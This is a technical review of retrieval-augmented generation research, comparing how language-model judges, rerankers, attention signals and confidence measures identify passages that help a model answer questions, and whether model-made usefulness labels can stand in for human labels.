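Often the first search doesn't find the evidence needed to answer the question. *Optimizing RAG Rerankers with LLM Feedback via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this as a limitation of its method, which can only reorder the passages already found. The problem is worst for questions that need several facts. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) searched 609 news articles for questions that each depend on two to four facts from different articles. The top ten passages contained at least one of the needed facts for 82% of the questions, but all the needed facts for only 19%.

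With those ten passages, GPT-5 answered 60% of 50 test questions correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 48% and Gemini 3 Flash 44%. When the prompt contained every article with a needed fact, along with 20 unrelated articles, the scores were 86%, 82% and 78%. The sample is small, and the longer prompts also gave the models whole articles instead of fragments. Still, when the prompt contained the evidence, the models answered most questions correctly despite the unrelated articles.

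Better searching can therefore improve answers more than better selection. In *Re-ranking and Late Interaction Drive Retrieval Quality* (2026), a test on scientific questions, rewriting the query and having a language model rerank the results raised the average answer score from 3.60 to 3.77 out of 5. Replacing the retriever with ColBERT, which compares texts word by word instead of as wholes, raised it to 3.94.

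But missing evidence can't be the whole explanation. In the UtilityQwen experiment, the hundred BGE results contained 87% of the gold passages for HotpotQA. (The paper prints 82.55%, but its recall figures beyond the first cut-off are running averages, which imply 87%.) On NQ, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 58.41% with all twenty retrieved passages to 74.59% when it was given only the ones measured to help it, but its own selection missed most of that gain.

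On other questions, a judge has nothing to add because the model already knows the answer, as ChatGPT did for 42.5% of NQ.

The judge also discards passages needed to answer the question. On the GTI lists for NQ, ChatGPT's utility selections missed the gold passage for 27% of the questions. For HotpotQA, UtilityQwen kept 64% of the gold passages, while RankQwen's top five contained 73%. Each lost passage can turn a right answer into a wrong one, which offsets part of the benefit of removing noise.

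An invented example shows how these effects combine. Of 100 questions, the model can answer 42 unaided, and the search misses the evidence for another 18, so selection could matter for the remaining 40. When the model reads all ten passages, it gets 24 of the 40 right and 16 wrong. The judge keeps the gold passage three times out of four. It keeps it for 12 of the 16 questions the model got wrong, and with less noise the model now gets 8 of those right. But it discards the gold passage for 6 of the 24 questions the model got right, and the model now gets those 6 wrong. The net gain is two questions out of 100.

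If the judge kept the gold passage nine times out of ten and nothing else changed, the gain would be about seven questions. Small improvements in recall can therefore matter more than large ones in precision. Qwen3-32B's selections for HotpotQA fit this. They included 79% of the gold passages, compared with 81% for its own top five, but contained fewer than half as many passages overall, and the answers improved by seven points.

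## Is a passage useful in itself, or only to a particular model?

In the UtilityQwen experiment, Qwen3-32B selected the passages that Llama 3.1-8B answered from. This approach works only if passages that look useful to one model also help another. Zhang and colleagues built SpecUBench to challenge that assumption. They count a passage as useful only if it corrects the model's own answer, so its usefulness can differ from model to model.

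### Human labels and measured labels

On NQ and MS MARCO-FQA, only about half of the passages that human annotators had marked as gold helped a given model. Many unmarked passages helped too, and the researchers read these and found most of them useful. They then compared how well each model answered from different sets of passages.

| Accuracy on NQ | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
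|---|---|---|---|---|
| No passages | 36.24 | 24.71 | 30.38 | 34.54 |
| All twenty retrieved passages | 58.12 | 58.41 | 60.73 | 64.08 |
| Human gold passages | 70.46 | 67.32 | 71.55 | 73.60 |
| Only the human gold passages that helped the model | 76.98 | 74.02 | 76.45 | 79.17 |
| All passages that helped the model, retrieved or gold | 80.30 | 78.60 | 80.68 | 82.16 |

Qwen3-8B answered 67.32% of the questions correctly when given human gold passages and 78.60% when given the passages measured to help it. The same change raised its accuracy from 88.04% to 95.84% on TriviaQA and from 64.86% to 71.21% on MS MARCO-FQA.

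Prior knowledge explains much of the disagreement between the two kinds of label, since the models already knew 25% to 36% of the answers on NQ. If the gold passages were spread evenly over the questions, prior knowledge would account for at least half of the gold passages that didn't help. On MS MARCO-FQA, the models knew only 17% to 21% of the answers, so prior knowledge would account for less than half.

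In the other cases, the model read a gold passage and still answered wrongly. *Evaluating the Utility of Grounding Documents with Reference-Free LLM-based Metrics* (Hua, Castellucci and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the children's television series *Balamory*. The question was who lives in the blue house, and the document was a table of characters, actors and houses flattened into one run of words. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, found the right name, Edie McCredie. A Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion parameters read the same document and answered "Mr. and Mrs. Green".

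Zhang and colleagues suggest that models find some gold passages hard to read, and they looked for signs of this in *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σᵢ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁))

where p is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. Perplexity is 1 if the model predicts every token with certainty, and it rises as the text becomes more surprising. Among the human gold passages, those that helped a model had lower perplexity for that model than those that didn't, especially on NQ. The stronger Qwen3 models had lower perplexity than the weaker ones, and they also made better use of gold passages on questions they couldn't answer unaided.

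Prior knowledge probably doesn't cause this pattern. Passages on familiar subjects should be easy to predict, but they count as not helping if the model can already answer the questions without them, so prior knowledge would tend to produce the opposite pattern. Still, the correlation doesn't show that being easier to read makes a passage useful. A passage full of names and figures might be hard to predict and also contain many plausible wrong answers. A better test would be to rewrite the same facts in plainer sentences and check whether the passage then helps.

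### How much of the advantage is built in?

The measured passages had an unfair advantage over the human gold passages. The researchers chose them by checking the model's answers against the correct answers, on the same questions they later used for the comparison. The models ran at temperature 0, so a single passage that corrected Qwen3-8B's answer during labelling should correct it again in the test. If the model already knew the answer, no passage could count as useful, so it presumably answered without one and was right again.

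Qwen3-8B's 78.60% is therefore roughly the 25% of questions it knew plus the 54% for which at least one candidate helped. It could get a question wrong only when no candidate helped or when several helpful passages together misled it. Zhang and colleagues fairly treat such scores as an upper bound on what selection could achieve, but the scores don't show that a judge could find these passages without seeing the answers.

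More than half of Qwen3-8B's accuracy gain over the human gold passages came from leaving out the ones that hadn't helped it. Removing those passages, without adding any others, raised accuracy from 67.32% to 74.02%.

Zhang and colleagues also gave each model the passages that had measurably helped the other models. These always led to worse answers than human gold passages did, and the researchers conclude that measured usefulness doesn't transfer between models. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, with passages from the twenty retrieved candidates. The figures in brackets are the percentages of questions the model named on the left could answer unaided.

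| Passages given to Qwen3-8B | NQ | TriviaQA | MS MARCO-FQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured for Llama 3.1-8B | 55.0 (36.2) | 73.7 (75.5) | 51.8 (19.1) |
| Measured for Qwen3-32B | 58.1 (34.5) | 77.7 (71.3) | 54.0 (20.8) |
| Measured for Qwen3-14B | 60.6 (30.4) | 80.4 (68.2) | 56.3 (20.7) |
| Measured for Qwen3-8B | 74.6 (24.7) | 94.7 (59.2) | 66.7 (17.5) |
| Human gold | 67.3 | 88.0 | 64.9 |
| All twenty | 58.4 | 87.6 | 42.8 |

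Much of the loss probably comes from missing passages. Llama 3.1-8B could answer 75.5% of the TriviaQA questions unaided, so at least three quarters of the questions had no passage that counted as useful to it. When Qwen3-8B received Llama's passages, it apparently had to answer all of those questions from memory, although it could answer only 59.2% of the whole question set that way. This would explain why it scored 14 points lower than with all twenty passages. Its low score is weak evidence of whether the passages that helped Llama would also have helped Qwen3-8B.

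The order of the scores fits this explanation. On NQ and TriviaQA, the more questions a model could answer unaided, the less its passages helped Qwen3-8B. The order is the same when Llama 3.1-8B or Qwen3-14B answers the questions.

MS MARCO-FQA gives better evidence of real differences between models, because all four could answer roughly the same share of its questions without passages. Qwen3-8B did worst with the passages found useful for Llama, the only model from another family. The Qwen3 models' labels of which passages helped also agreed more with each other than with Llama's. But Qwen3-8B still scored nine points higher with Llama's passages than with all twenty, so much of their usefulness was common to both models.

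A cleaner test would use only questions that neither model can answer without a passage, and check how often a passage that helps one model also helps the other. Replacing the yes/no label with a graded one would also help. *SePer* (2025) defines usefulness as the change in the probability a model gives the correct answer, which it estimates by sampling several answers and grouping those with the same meaning. By this measure, a passage that raises the probability from 45% to 55% would be slightly useful. SpecUBench would label it either useful or not useful, depending on a single answer.

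### One reranker for several models

Chandra, Ganguly and Ounis (2026), in *LURE-RAG*, found that a reranker trained on one model's answers worked well with other models, which suggests that usefulness is not mostly specific to each model. They had Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, answer questions from one passage at a time, and scored each passage by the quality of the answer. They then trained two rerankers on these scores to reorder ten search results, so that the best five could go into the prompt.

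LURE-RAG is a set of small decision trees. It uses 14 simple features, such as the passage's BM25 score, its length and the rarity of its words, and does not interpret the passage as a language model would. The other version, UR-RAG, uses a small neural network that compares the meanings of the question and the passage. The researchers then used both, without retraining, for two models from other families.

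| Accuracy with five passages | Phi-3-mini | Llama 3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ, BM25's order | 26.8 | 28.8 | 35.5 |
| NQ, LURE-RAG | 28.2 | 28.9 | 37.1 |
| NQ, UR-RAG | 29.3 | 30.0 | 38.2 |
| TriviaQA, BM25's order | 34.9 | 28.4 | 39.8 |
| TriviaQA, LURE-RAG | 35.7 | 29.7 | 40.6 |
| TriviaQA, UR-RAG | 36.8 | 31.1 | 41.9 |

UR-RAG improved on BM25's ranking by about two points on average, both for Phi-3-mini and for the two models whose answers it was not trained on. Chandra and colleagues conclude that a reranker trained on one model's answers can work for models of other sizes.

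This contradicts SpecUBench less directly than it seems to. Chandra and colleagues score a passage by the answer the model gives with it, without subtracting what the model could do unaided. A passage can therefore get full marks even if Phi-3-mini could have answered correctly without it, which removes the biggest source of disagreement in SpecUBench. LURE-RAG also couldn't learn much about what a particular model needs, because its decisions depend mostly on the BM25 score. The researchers didn't train rerankers on the other two models' own answers, and those rerankers might have worked even better.

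*Learning to Rank for Multiple Retrieval-Augmented Models through Iterative Utility Maximization* (Salemi and Zamani, 2024) compared shared and separate training of rerankers. It used 18 question-answering and fact-finding systems, three for each of six collections. The three systems for each collection differed in their language model or in how the model took in the retrieved text. The average score was 59.86 with separate rerankers, each trained on one system's results, 60.43 with one reranker per collection, and 60.85 with a single reranker for all 18 systems. Repeating the shared training with new search results raised the last score to 61.34.

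Pooling the results gave the reranker more examples to learn from, which evidently mattered more than tailoring it to one system. But the shared reranker also received a code identifying the task and the model, so it could still learn to rank passages differently for each model. Salemi and Zamani report that its rankings did differ considerably between models doing the same task. The models had only 60 or 140 million parameters, so the passages that helped them may not be the ones that help current models.

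### Choices by a stronger model

Without the correct answer, a working system can only ask a model which passages look useful. The SpecUBench results suggest that the model's selections are weak evidence of which passages help that model in particular. Zhang and colleagues had each of their four models select passages from a list, using a drafted answer, and then gave every selection to every model. Here are the accuracies of Llama 3.1-8B, which gained the most from the other models' selections.

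| Passages selected by | NQ | HotpotQA | 2WikiQA | TriviaQA | MS MARCO-FQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 59.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 | 89.1 | 40.8 | 88.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.8 | 42.0 | 39.5 | 89.3 | 41.6 | 89.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.2 | 42.0 | 40.4 | 89.6 | 41.2 | 90.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 59.9 | 42.7 | 41.3 | 89.8 | 41.2 | 89.9 |

On all six collections, Llama answered better from passages selected by any Qwen3 model than from passages it selected itself. The largest gain was five points, on 2WikiQA with Qwen3-32B's selection. Elsewhere the gains were below two points.

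Zhang and colleagues call it a "universal trend" that models answer best from a stronger model's selections, but their results include exceptions. Qwen3-8B did best with its own selections on NQ and MS MARCO-FQA. It scored 58.6% on NQ, against 58.0% with either larger model's selections, and the margin on MS MARCO-FQA was 0.2 points.

When models select useful passages, they seem to judge whether a passage would help a reader in general rather than their own particular needs, and a stronger model does this better. On NQ, Qwen3-8B scored at least 14 points higher with the passages measured as useful to it than with those measured as useful to another model. When the models selected passages by their own judgement, Qwen3-8B's advantage from using its own set was about one point at most.

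The result doesn't rule out that the models can recognize some gaps in their own knowledge. Llama might have this ability but misread so many passages that Qwen3-32B's more accurate reading outweighs it. To separate the effects of knowing the gaps and reading accurately, a researcher could tell Qwen3-32B which questions Llama answers incorrectly without passages and check whether its selections for Llama improve.

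General judgements let a system builder use one strong judge for several cheaper answering models, which is an advantage. The SpecUBench prompt asks for information that is new to the judge, but a judge selecting passages for another model would need to identify what is new to that model.

### Signals from the answering model

The answering model also produces signals of a passage's usefulness that don't depend on its explicit judgment. Zhang and colleagues tested two of them on SpecUBench: the likelihood of the drafted answer given each passage, and *attention*, the weight the model places on the passage while writing its answer.

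| NDCG@5 on SpecUBench | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever's order | 52.29 | 52.11 | 50.65 | 51.19 |
| Attention | 38.24 | 44.50 | – | – |
| Likelihood | 61.28 | 63.80 | 64.27 | 62.71 |
| Written ranking, no draft | 58.89 | 63.77 | 64.49 | 63.22 |
| Written ranking, with draft | 60.44 | 64.57 | 65.21 | 64.00 |

Asking for a ranking worked about as well as measuring likelihood. With a draft in the prompt, written rankings were about one point better for the three Qwen3 models, and likelihood was about one point better for Llama. Although likelihood comes from the model that will answer, it wasn't much better than a written ranking at identifying which passages help that model.

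Ranking the passages by attention did worse than leaving them in the retriever's order. It also led to less accurate answers: Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 55.75% with the five passages that received the most attention and 58.05% with the retriever's top five. Zhang and colleagues conclude that attention is not a reliable guide to what a passage contributes.

That conclusion may be too broad, because the result depends on how one reads the attention. A language model has many attention heads, small components that each spread a weight of 1 over the tokens in the text so far. An 8-billion-parameter Llama has about a thousand, and most of them do something other than find evidence. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, picked out the few heads that matter most for finding evidence. For a head h, a question q and a passage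 d, they calculate

score_h(q, d) = (1/|q|) × Σ (attention from each token of q to each token of d)

where |q| is the number of tokens in the question. They use fewer than a hundred questions with known gold passages to find the heads that give those passages the highest scores. They then rank new passages by the average score of the best 16 heads, or 32 in a larger model. To correct for passages that attract attention whatever the question is, they subtract the score that each passage gets when the question is just "N/A".

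Switching off the top 32 heads in Llama 3.1-8B left it almost unable to find a fact hidden in a long text, so the model seems to use these heads to find information. The table gives average ranking scores over eleven public search collections.

| Method | Llama 3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B | Llama 3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 38.4 | 38.4 | 38.4 | 38.4 |
| Written ranking (RankGPT) | 39.0 | 43.6 | 46.3 | 51.9 |
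| Attention, all heads | 46.1 | 42.8 | 48.5 | 47.1 |
| Attention, selected heads | 48.5 | 44.2 | 49.7 | 50.1 |

For the three smaller models, ranking passages by attention from selected heads worked better than having the model write out a ranking, but this was not true for the 70-billion-parameter model. The advantage was largest for the smallest model, whose written rankings were hardly better than BM25's. Small models may be better at locating relevant passages than at writing out a ranking. Even attention from all heads ranked passages much better than BM25, so SpecUBench may have found poor results because it measured attention while the model wrote its answer instead of while it read the question. But these collections test relevance, and nobody seems to have tested selected heads against measured usefulness.

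*Learning to Route Queries to Heads for Attention-based Re-ranking* (2026) argues that the best attention heads differ between questions and proposes choosing them for each one. *Re³Rank* (2026) also takes passage scores directly from selected heads, so the model doesn't have to write out a list of numbers.

### Confidence without a correct answer

Hua and colleagues use the model's confidence in its answer. Their measure, GROGU, resembles the information gain that Song and colleagues used to remove passages, and it doesn't need the correct answer either. For a question q and a set of documents D,

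GROGU(q, D) = confidence(answer with D) − confidence(answer without D)

Confidence is the average uncertainty (*entropy*) over the answer's tokens, with the sign reversed.

Averaging entropy over every token can make a wrong answer look more confident than a correct one. This happened when Hua and colleagues asked a model who hosted the quiz show *They Think It's All Over*. Given the gold passage, the model correctly answered "Nick Hancock, followed by Lee Mack", with an average entropy of 0.569. Given a passage without the answer, it wrote that Jonathan Ross hosted the show and repeated the full title. The average entropy of this answer was only 0.466, because copying a title involves no uncertainty.

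GROGU avoids this by averaging only over *key tokens*, whose entropy changes by more than 0.05 when the document is removed from the prompt. If there are none, it uses the 10% of tokens with the highest entropy. The key tokens exclude most of the copied title, so the entropy of the wrong answer rises to 1.024 while that of the right one stays at 0.569, and the gold passage scores better.

On NQ, the gold passage scored higher than the best-ranked passage without the answer for 78% of questions with Phi-4 and 82% with Qwen2.5-7B. Guessing would get 50%. Two models with 32 billion parameters got 80% and 76%, so the larger models did no better. None of these tests included altered passages, which could make a model confident in a wrong answer.

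Hua and colleagues also tested whether the signal is specific to a model. For each question, they arranged ten documents in three ways, with the gold document first, fifth or last, and used each model's confidence to choose one arrangement. Each model then answered once with the arrangement chosen using its own confidence and once with the one chosen using the confidence of another model of similar size.

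| Accuracy | Own choice | Other model's choice | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (14B) | 74.7 | 72.5 | 72.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.3 | 66.3 | 66.0 |
| Olmo 3.1-32B | 66.2 | 64.9 | 63.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 84.7 | 83.5 | 83.8 |

Every model did best with its own choice, and another model's choice was usually no better than a random one. These choices were made without the correct answers, so the advantage isn't built in as it is in SpecUBench. But all three versions contained the same ten documents, so the test shows that models differ in which position of the gold passage works best for them. It doesn't show whether they need different passages.

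The signal can also replace human labels in training. Hua and colleagues used it to train a model that rewrites questions from a conversation into search queries. With BM25 as the retriever, Qwen2.5-7B answered 60.5% of the questions in one collection correctly, compared with 56.0% when the rewriter was trained on randomly chosen rewrites.

### Passages that help only together

A passage's usefulness depends on the other passages in the prompt as well as on the model. When Hua and colleagues put the gold passage beside the four top search results, Qwen2.5-7B answered 80.3% of the questions correctly. When they replaced the search results with four random documents, it answered 88.2% correctly. The search results were on the right subject, but they distracted the model more than the unrelated documents did.

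Other passages can also make a passage useful. Suppose a model can't name the director of *Jaws* and is asked where the director was born. Passage A says that Steven Spielberg directed the film, and passage B says that Spielberg was born in Cincinnati.

| Passages in the prompt | Correct answer? |
|---|---|
| none | no |
| A | no |
| B | no |
| A and B | yes |

Tested separately, both passages have a utility of 0. But if the model already has A, the utility of adding B is

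u(B | A) = Acc(L(q, {A, B})) − Acc(L(q, {A})) = 1

A third passage that also names Spielberg as the director would add nothing to this pair, although it could take the place of A.

Measuring such effects directly would take many model runs, because the model would have to answer the question again for each combination of passages, and twenty passages form 190 pairs and more than a million possible sets. *Modeling Contextual Passage Utility for Multihop Question Answering* (2025) avoids this by using the written reasoning of OpenAI's model o1 to find the order in which o1 used the passages. GPT-4o then rated each passage from 1 to 5 given that order, and a small model learned to predict the ratings.

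*Reasoning-Aware Utility Estimation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Saleminezhad, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) also starts from a model's reasoning over the whole list of passages. It scores the list by the citations the model makes as it reasons. For Llama 3.1-8B, these scores had an average correlation of 0.64 with whether the answers were correct, compared with 0.45 for MRR with human labels and 0.25 for eRAG, which tests each passage alone.

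Some of that lead probably comes from refusals, because the citation score drops when the model declines to answer, and a refusal is unlikely to be marked correct. Saleminezhad and colleagues also asked the model afterwards to rate how much it had relied on each passage. These ratings had an average correlation of 0.48, which was lower than the citation score's and only slightly higher than MRR's.

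These citations come only after the model has read everything and answered. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting from Ranking to Set Selection for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, instead choose a set before the answer. Their method, SETR, gives a model the question and twenty passages and asks it to work in three steps:

1. List the information needed to answer the question. For the *Jaws* question, this is who directed the film and where that person was born.
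2. Find the passages that supply each item. Passage A supplies the director, and passage B the birthplace.
3. Choose the passages that together cover the needs with clear and varied information. Here the model would keep A and B and could drop another passage that only names the director.

Lee and colleagues compared set selection with ranking by having GPT-4o do both on the same search results. Llama 3.1-8B then answered multi-hop questions using either the selected set or the top five ranked passages.

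| Answer F1 | HotpotQA | 2WikiQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 34.45 | 28.06 | 13.25 |
| Ranking after step-by-step reasoning | 35.26 | 28.18 | 13.51 |
| Set selection without reasoning | 40.12 | 31.14 | 16.37 |
| Set selection after step-by-step reasoning | 39.44 | 31.07 | 15.56 |
| Set selection after listing the needs | 40.49 | 31.09 | 16.91 |

Selecting a set of passages scored three to six points higher than ranking them, but listing the needs improved on selection without reasoning by at most half a point. Most of the benefit therefore came from asking the model for a set, whose size it could choose, instead of a ranking with a fixed cut-off.

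Lee and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1-8B to imitate GPT-4o's selections. The trained model selected 2.9 passages on average and gave an F1 of 38.11 on HotpotQA. The same model trained to rank passages gave 35.04 with its top five. They report that their selector still scored higher when they varied how many passages the rankers supplied, so its shorter prompts probably don't fully explain the advantage.

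It is less clear that the selector found better combinations of passages. On MultiHopRAG, a collection of questions about news articles, its sets contained 36.7% of the needed evidence, hardly more than the 36.0% in GPT-4o's top five. Its precision was higher, at 22.7% against 18.0%, because it left out more of the passages that weren't needed. Any good selector would do that, whether or not it considered how the passages fit together.

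*QUBO-Optimized Evidence Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering with Unconventional Solvers* (2026) gives each pair of passages a bonus if they meet different needs and a penalty if they repeat each other, then searches for the set with the best total. In the *Jaws* example, A and B would get the bonus, while two passages that both name Spielberg as the director would get the penalty.

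All of these methods can combine only the passages that the search has found, and a multi-hop question often doesn't name what the second passage is about. *DeFT-RAG* (2026) gives the example of a question that needs passages about Kevin Drew and Toronto but mentions neither. An ordinary search returned passages that shared words with the question, including some about greyhound dogs and a model of Greyhound coach. The same kind of search found all the needed passages for only 7% of three-step MuSiQue questions.

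## Can the judgements stand in for human labels?

Human labels are expensive. According to *LLM-Driven Usefulness Labeling for IR Evaluation*, judging the 86,000 documents in one public search evaluation with only 50 topics took more than 700 hours of work and cost about $15,000.

Search developers could use a language model's labels to train a retriever, compare retrievers, or filter the passages used to write an answer. Wrong labels do more harm in some of these uses than in others. Training uses hundreds of thousands of examples, so a retriever can learn the right pattern even if many labels are wrong. A comparison averages over many questions, so it can also be reliable despite wrong labels, as long as the mistakes don't favour one retriever. Filtering passages for a single answer involves no such averaging. If the question is when the Housing Act was passed and the model rejects the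 only passage that gives the date, the answer will probably be wrong.

### Training a retriever

A retriever has to search millions of passages in a fraction of a second, so a large model can't read them all for every question. Even a small selector such as UtilityQwen reads only what a retriever has already found. But a large model can label a training set once, and the retriever can learn from those labels.

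Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested this on nearly 500,000 MS MARCO questions in *Utility-Focused LLM Annotation for Retrieval and Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, the final version of *Leveraging LLMs for Utility-Focused Annotation*. As in the comparison of relevance and utility labels, Qwen-2.5-32B selected the relevant passages, drafted an answer from them and then selected the useful ones, an average of 2.9 per question. In a second version, it ranked the relevant passages by usefulness instead, and the researchers kept the top 10%, or about one per question. People had marked 71.3% of these passages.

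Dense retrievers usually learn from one good passage per question. The retriever gives each passage *d* a score s(q, d) for question *q*, and training reduces

loss = −log [exp s(q, d⁺) ÷ (exp s(q, d⁺) + Σ exp s(q, d⁻))]

where d⁺ is the good passage and the sum covers the passages labelled as not useful. The loss approaches 0 as the good passage's score rises above the others. With several good passages, one could apply the formula to each in turn, but a wrong label would then pull the retriever towards a bad passage. Zhang and colleagues instead add up the good passages:

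loss = −log [Σ exp s(q, d⁺) ÷ (Σ exp s(q, d⁺) + Σ exp s(q, d⁻))]

Suppose the model correctly labels the chlorophyll passage as useful but wrongly labels the tourist passage as useful too. The value of exp s is 17 for chlorophyll, 1 for tourists, and 2 for all the other passages together. The first formula gives a loss of 0.11 for chlorophyll and 1.10 for tourists, so training would mainly raise the tourist passage's score. The second gives −log(18/20), which is also 0.11, so training would change the scores little. This limits the harm from the wrong label only if the retriever already prefers the better passage. If the two scores were swapped, the second loss would be just as low, and training would do little to correct the retriever's preference for the tourist passage.

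On MS MARCO's own test questions, the retriever trained on human labels did better, with an MRR@10 of 38.6%, against 35.3% to 35.7% for retrievers trained on the model's labels. The test may account for some of this difference, because it counts only passages that people marked, and Thakur and colleagues found that MS MARCO's labels miss many good ones. A retriever trained on the same kind of label is more likely to miss the same passages.

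On BEIR, a group of public search collections that includes medicine and science, the model's labels did better, with an average score of up to 45.3 compared with 43.1 for human labels. The pattern was the same for the answers that models wrote from the retrieved passages, with human labels leading to better answers on MS MARCO and the model's labels to better ones on NQ and HotpotQA.

Retrievers trained on utility labels also outperformed those trained on the model's relevance labels. They even outperformed retrievers trained on labels made by checking whether a passage helped a model produce the known correct answer. Zhang and colleagues argue that a retriever trained on that last kind of label learns one task and one way of scoring it, and so does worse on other tasks and scoring methods.

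The best results came from combining the model's labels with human labels. Training the retriever first on the model's labels and then on human labels for 20% of the questions gave an MRR@10 of 38.2% on MS MARCO, almost the same as training on human labels alone. Using all the human labels in the second stage gave significantly better results than human labels alone.

Zhang and colleagues estimate the cost of labelling at $339 for the model and about $1.37 million for people. But the model's labels still depended partly on human work, because every list of candidates included the passage that people had marked. On a new collection, the model could choose only from the passages the retrievers found, and for some questions none of those would be useful.

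Ghosh, Mukhopadhyay and Chatterjee tried another kind of label in *Assessing the Downstream Utility of Evidence-Aware Retrieval in RAG* and found no reliable benefit from training on it. Gemma3-27B split each passage into separate claims, and GPT-4.1 graded the passage from 0 to 3 by how well its claims supported an answer. A grade of 0 meant no supporting evidence, 1 meant partial or insufficient evidence, and 2 or 3 counted as *answer support*.

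They used these grades to choose bad examples for training a small reranker, giving equal weight to passages graded 0 and 1. They trained a control reranker on the same number of bad examples with similar BM25 ranks, chosen without regard to the grades. Using the grades raised NDCG@10 over the control by 0.27 points on NFCorpus (medicine), 0.21 on TREC-COVID (research on COVID-19) and 0.72 on SciFact (scientific claims), but all three differences could be due to chance. Giving more weight to the passages with partial evidence didn't help reliably either.

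This doesn't contradict the MS MARCO result. Zhang and colleagues used labels to choose the good examples for nearly 500,000 questions, while Ghosh and colleagues changed only the bad examples and had between 50 and 188 questions per collection. The 95% confidence interval for SciFact runs from −0.3 to +1.9 points, so a worthwhile gain is still possible.

### Usefulness to a person searching

Comparing a model's labels with people's requires deciding whom the passage should be useful to. In studies of search sessions, a document is useful if it helps the searcher with the task that prompted the search. Wang, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Leveraging LLMs to Evaluate Usefulness of Document* that this differs from the utility that Zhang and colleagues studied for RAG. Usefulness to a searcher depends on the searcher's situation, and researchers usually measure it only for documents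 the searcher clicked on.

*LLM-Driven Usefulness Labeling for IR Evaluation* compared models' labels with the ratings, from 0 to 3, that searchers gave the documents they opened. The ratings come from two collections, one of 447 sessions by 50 people working on nine set tasks and the other of 2,024 shorter sessions by 42 people. The models received each document's title and summary, along with signals such as how long the person spent on the page and how satisfied they were with the search.

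The best Spearman correlation with the searchers' ratings was 0.38 for the set tasks and 0.37 for the shorter sessions. For the shorter sessions, the best was 0.48 when the study calculated correlations within each query and averaged them. Human relevance labels in the prompt accounted for much of the performance. On the set tasks, two models reached 0.32 and 0.33 with relevance labels alone, and 0.36 and 0.37 when the prompt also included satisfaction and behaviour.

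These correlations are low, but other people don't do much better. *LLM-Driven Usefulness Judgment for Web Search Evaluation* (Dewan, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) compares several sources of labels with searchers' own ratings from 225 sessions. The table includes Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement between two sets of labels that is 1 when they match perfectly and 0 when they match only as often as expected by chance.

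| Source of the labels | Spearman correlation | Cohen's κ | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other people | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Decision trees trained on searchers' ratings | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o, method of Wang and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.3-70B, one document at a time | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.3-70B, whole session and rubric | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.38 |

Wang and colleagues have the model pick the very useful documents first, then the fairly useful ones among the rest, and so on down the scale, with a vote at each step. They report that the resulting labels predicted searchers' satisfaction better than relevance labels did. The rubric in the last row is a set of rules for each grade, which another model drafted from labelled sessions and the researchers edited.

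Dewan and colleagues conclude that models can match or exceed human agreement. Llama was clearly better than outside annotators at ranking documents, but it matched the exact grades only about as often as they did. It also had information that they would normally lack, including the searcher's satisfaction, which depends partly on having found useful documents. The decision trees matched the grades best and used no satisfaction ratings.

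The results are weak evidence of how well a model can judge passages for another model. An outside judge of a search session has to guess what the person wanted and had already read, while a judge in a RAG system can see the whole prompt and lacks only the answering model's prior knowledge. Human labels are also an imperfect standard for RAG, because only about half of the gold passages on NQ helped a given model.

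### Comparing retrievers

A model can mislabel many passages and still put retrievers in the right order. If its mistakes are random, they affect every retriever about equally and mostly cancel out over many questions. This seems to hold reasonably well for relevance. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) cites earlier work in which rankings of search systems by model labels and by human labels had a Kendall's τ of 0.8 or higher. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) reports that the two sets of labels differed on individual passages but gave similar rankings by NDCG and MRR, though not by precision and recall over the top ten.

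Ghosh and colleagues tested what happens when a model applies a stricter standard than relevance. They gave credit only to passages that people had marked as relevant and that GPT-4.1 had graded 2 or 3. They then rescored search results from 10 or 11 systems on each of five collections.

| Collection | Questions | Pairs of systems that swapped places | Kendall's τ | Chance of as much change from random removal |
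|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-COVID | 50 | 14 of 45 | 0.378 | 2% |
| SciFact | 300 | 10 of 45 | 0.556 | 31% |
| TREC Deep Learning 2019 | 43 | 10 of 55 | 0.636 | 48% |
| NFCorpus | 323 | 6 of 45 | 0.733 | 11% |
| TREC Deep Learning 2020 | 54 | 7 of 55 | 0.746 | 21% |

(The numbers of pairs follow from the numbers of systems.)

The order of the systems changed on all five collections, and a different system came first on four of them. But removing labels for any reason makes a ranking less stable, so the researchers also removed the same number at random, 100,000 times, and measured how much the order changed. TREC-COVID was the only collection where GPT-4.1's grades changed the order more than random removal usually did. On the other four, having fewer labels could by itself explain the new order.

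TREC-COVID was set apart by how unevenly the systems had depended on the passages GPT-4.1 rejected. Those passages supplied 47.5% of the original DCG@10 for one retriever, Contriever, and 13.6% for another, SPLADE-v3, a gap of about 34 points. On the other collections, the largest gap between any two systems was about 7 points. The number of labels removed doesn't explain why TREC-COVID was different, since GPT-4.1 rejected only 56.6% of the marked passages there, compared with 81.4% on NFCorpus.

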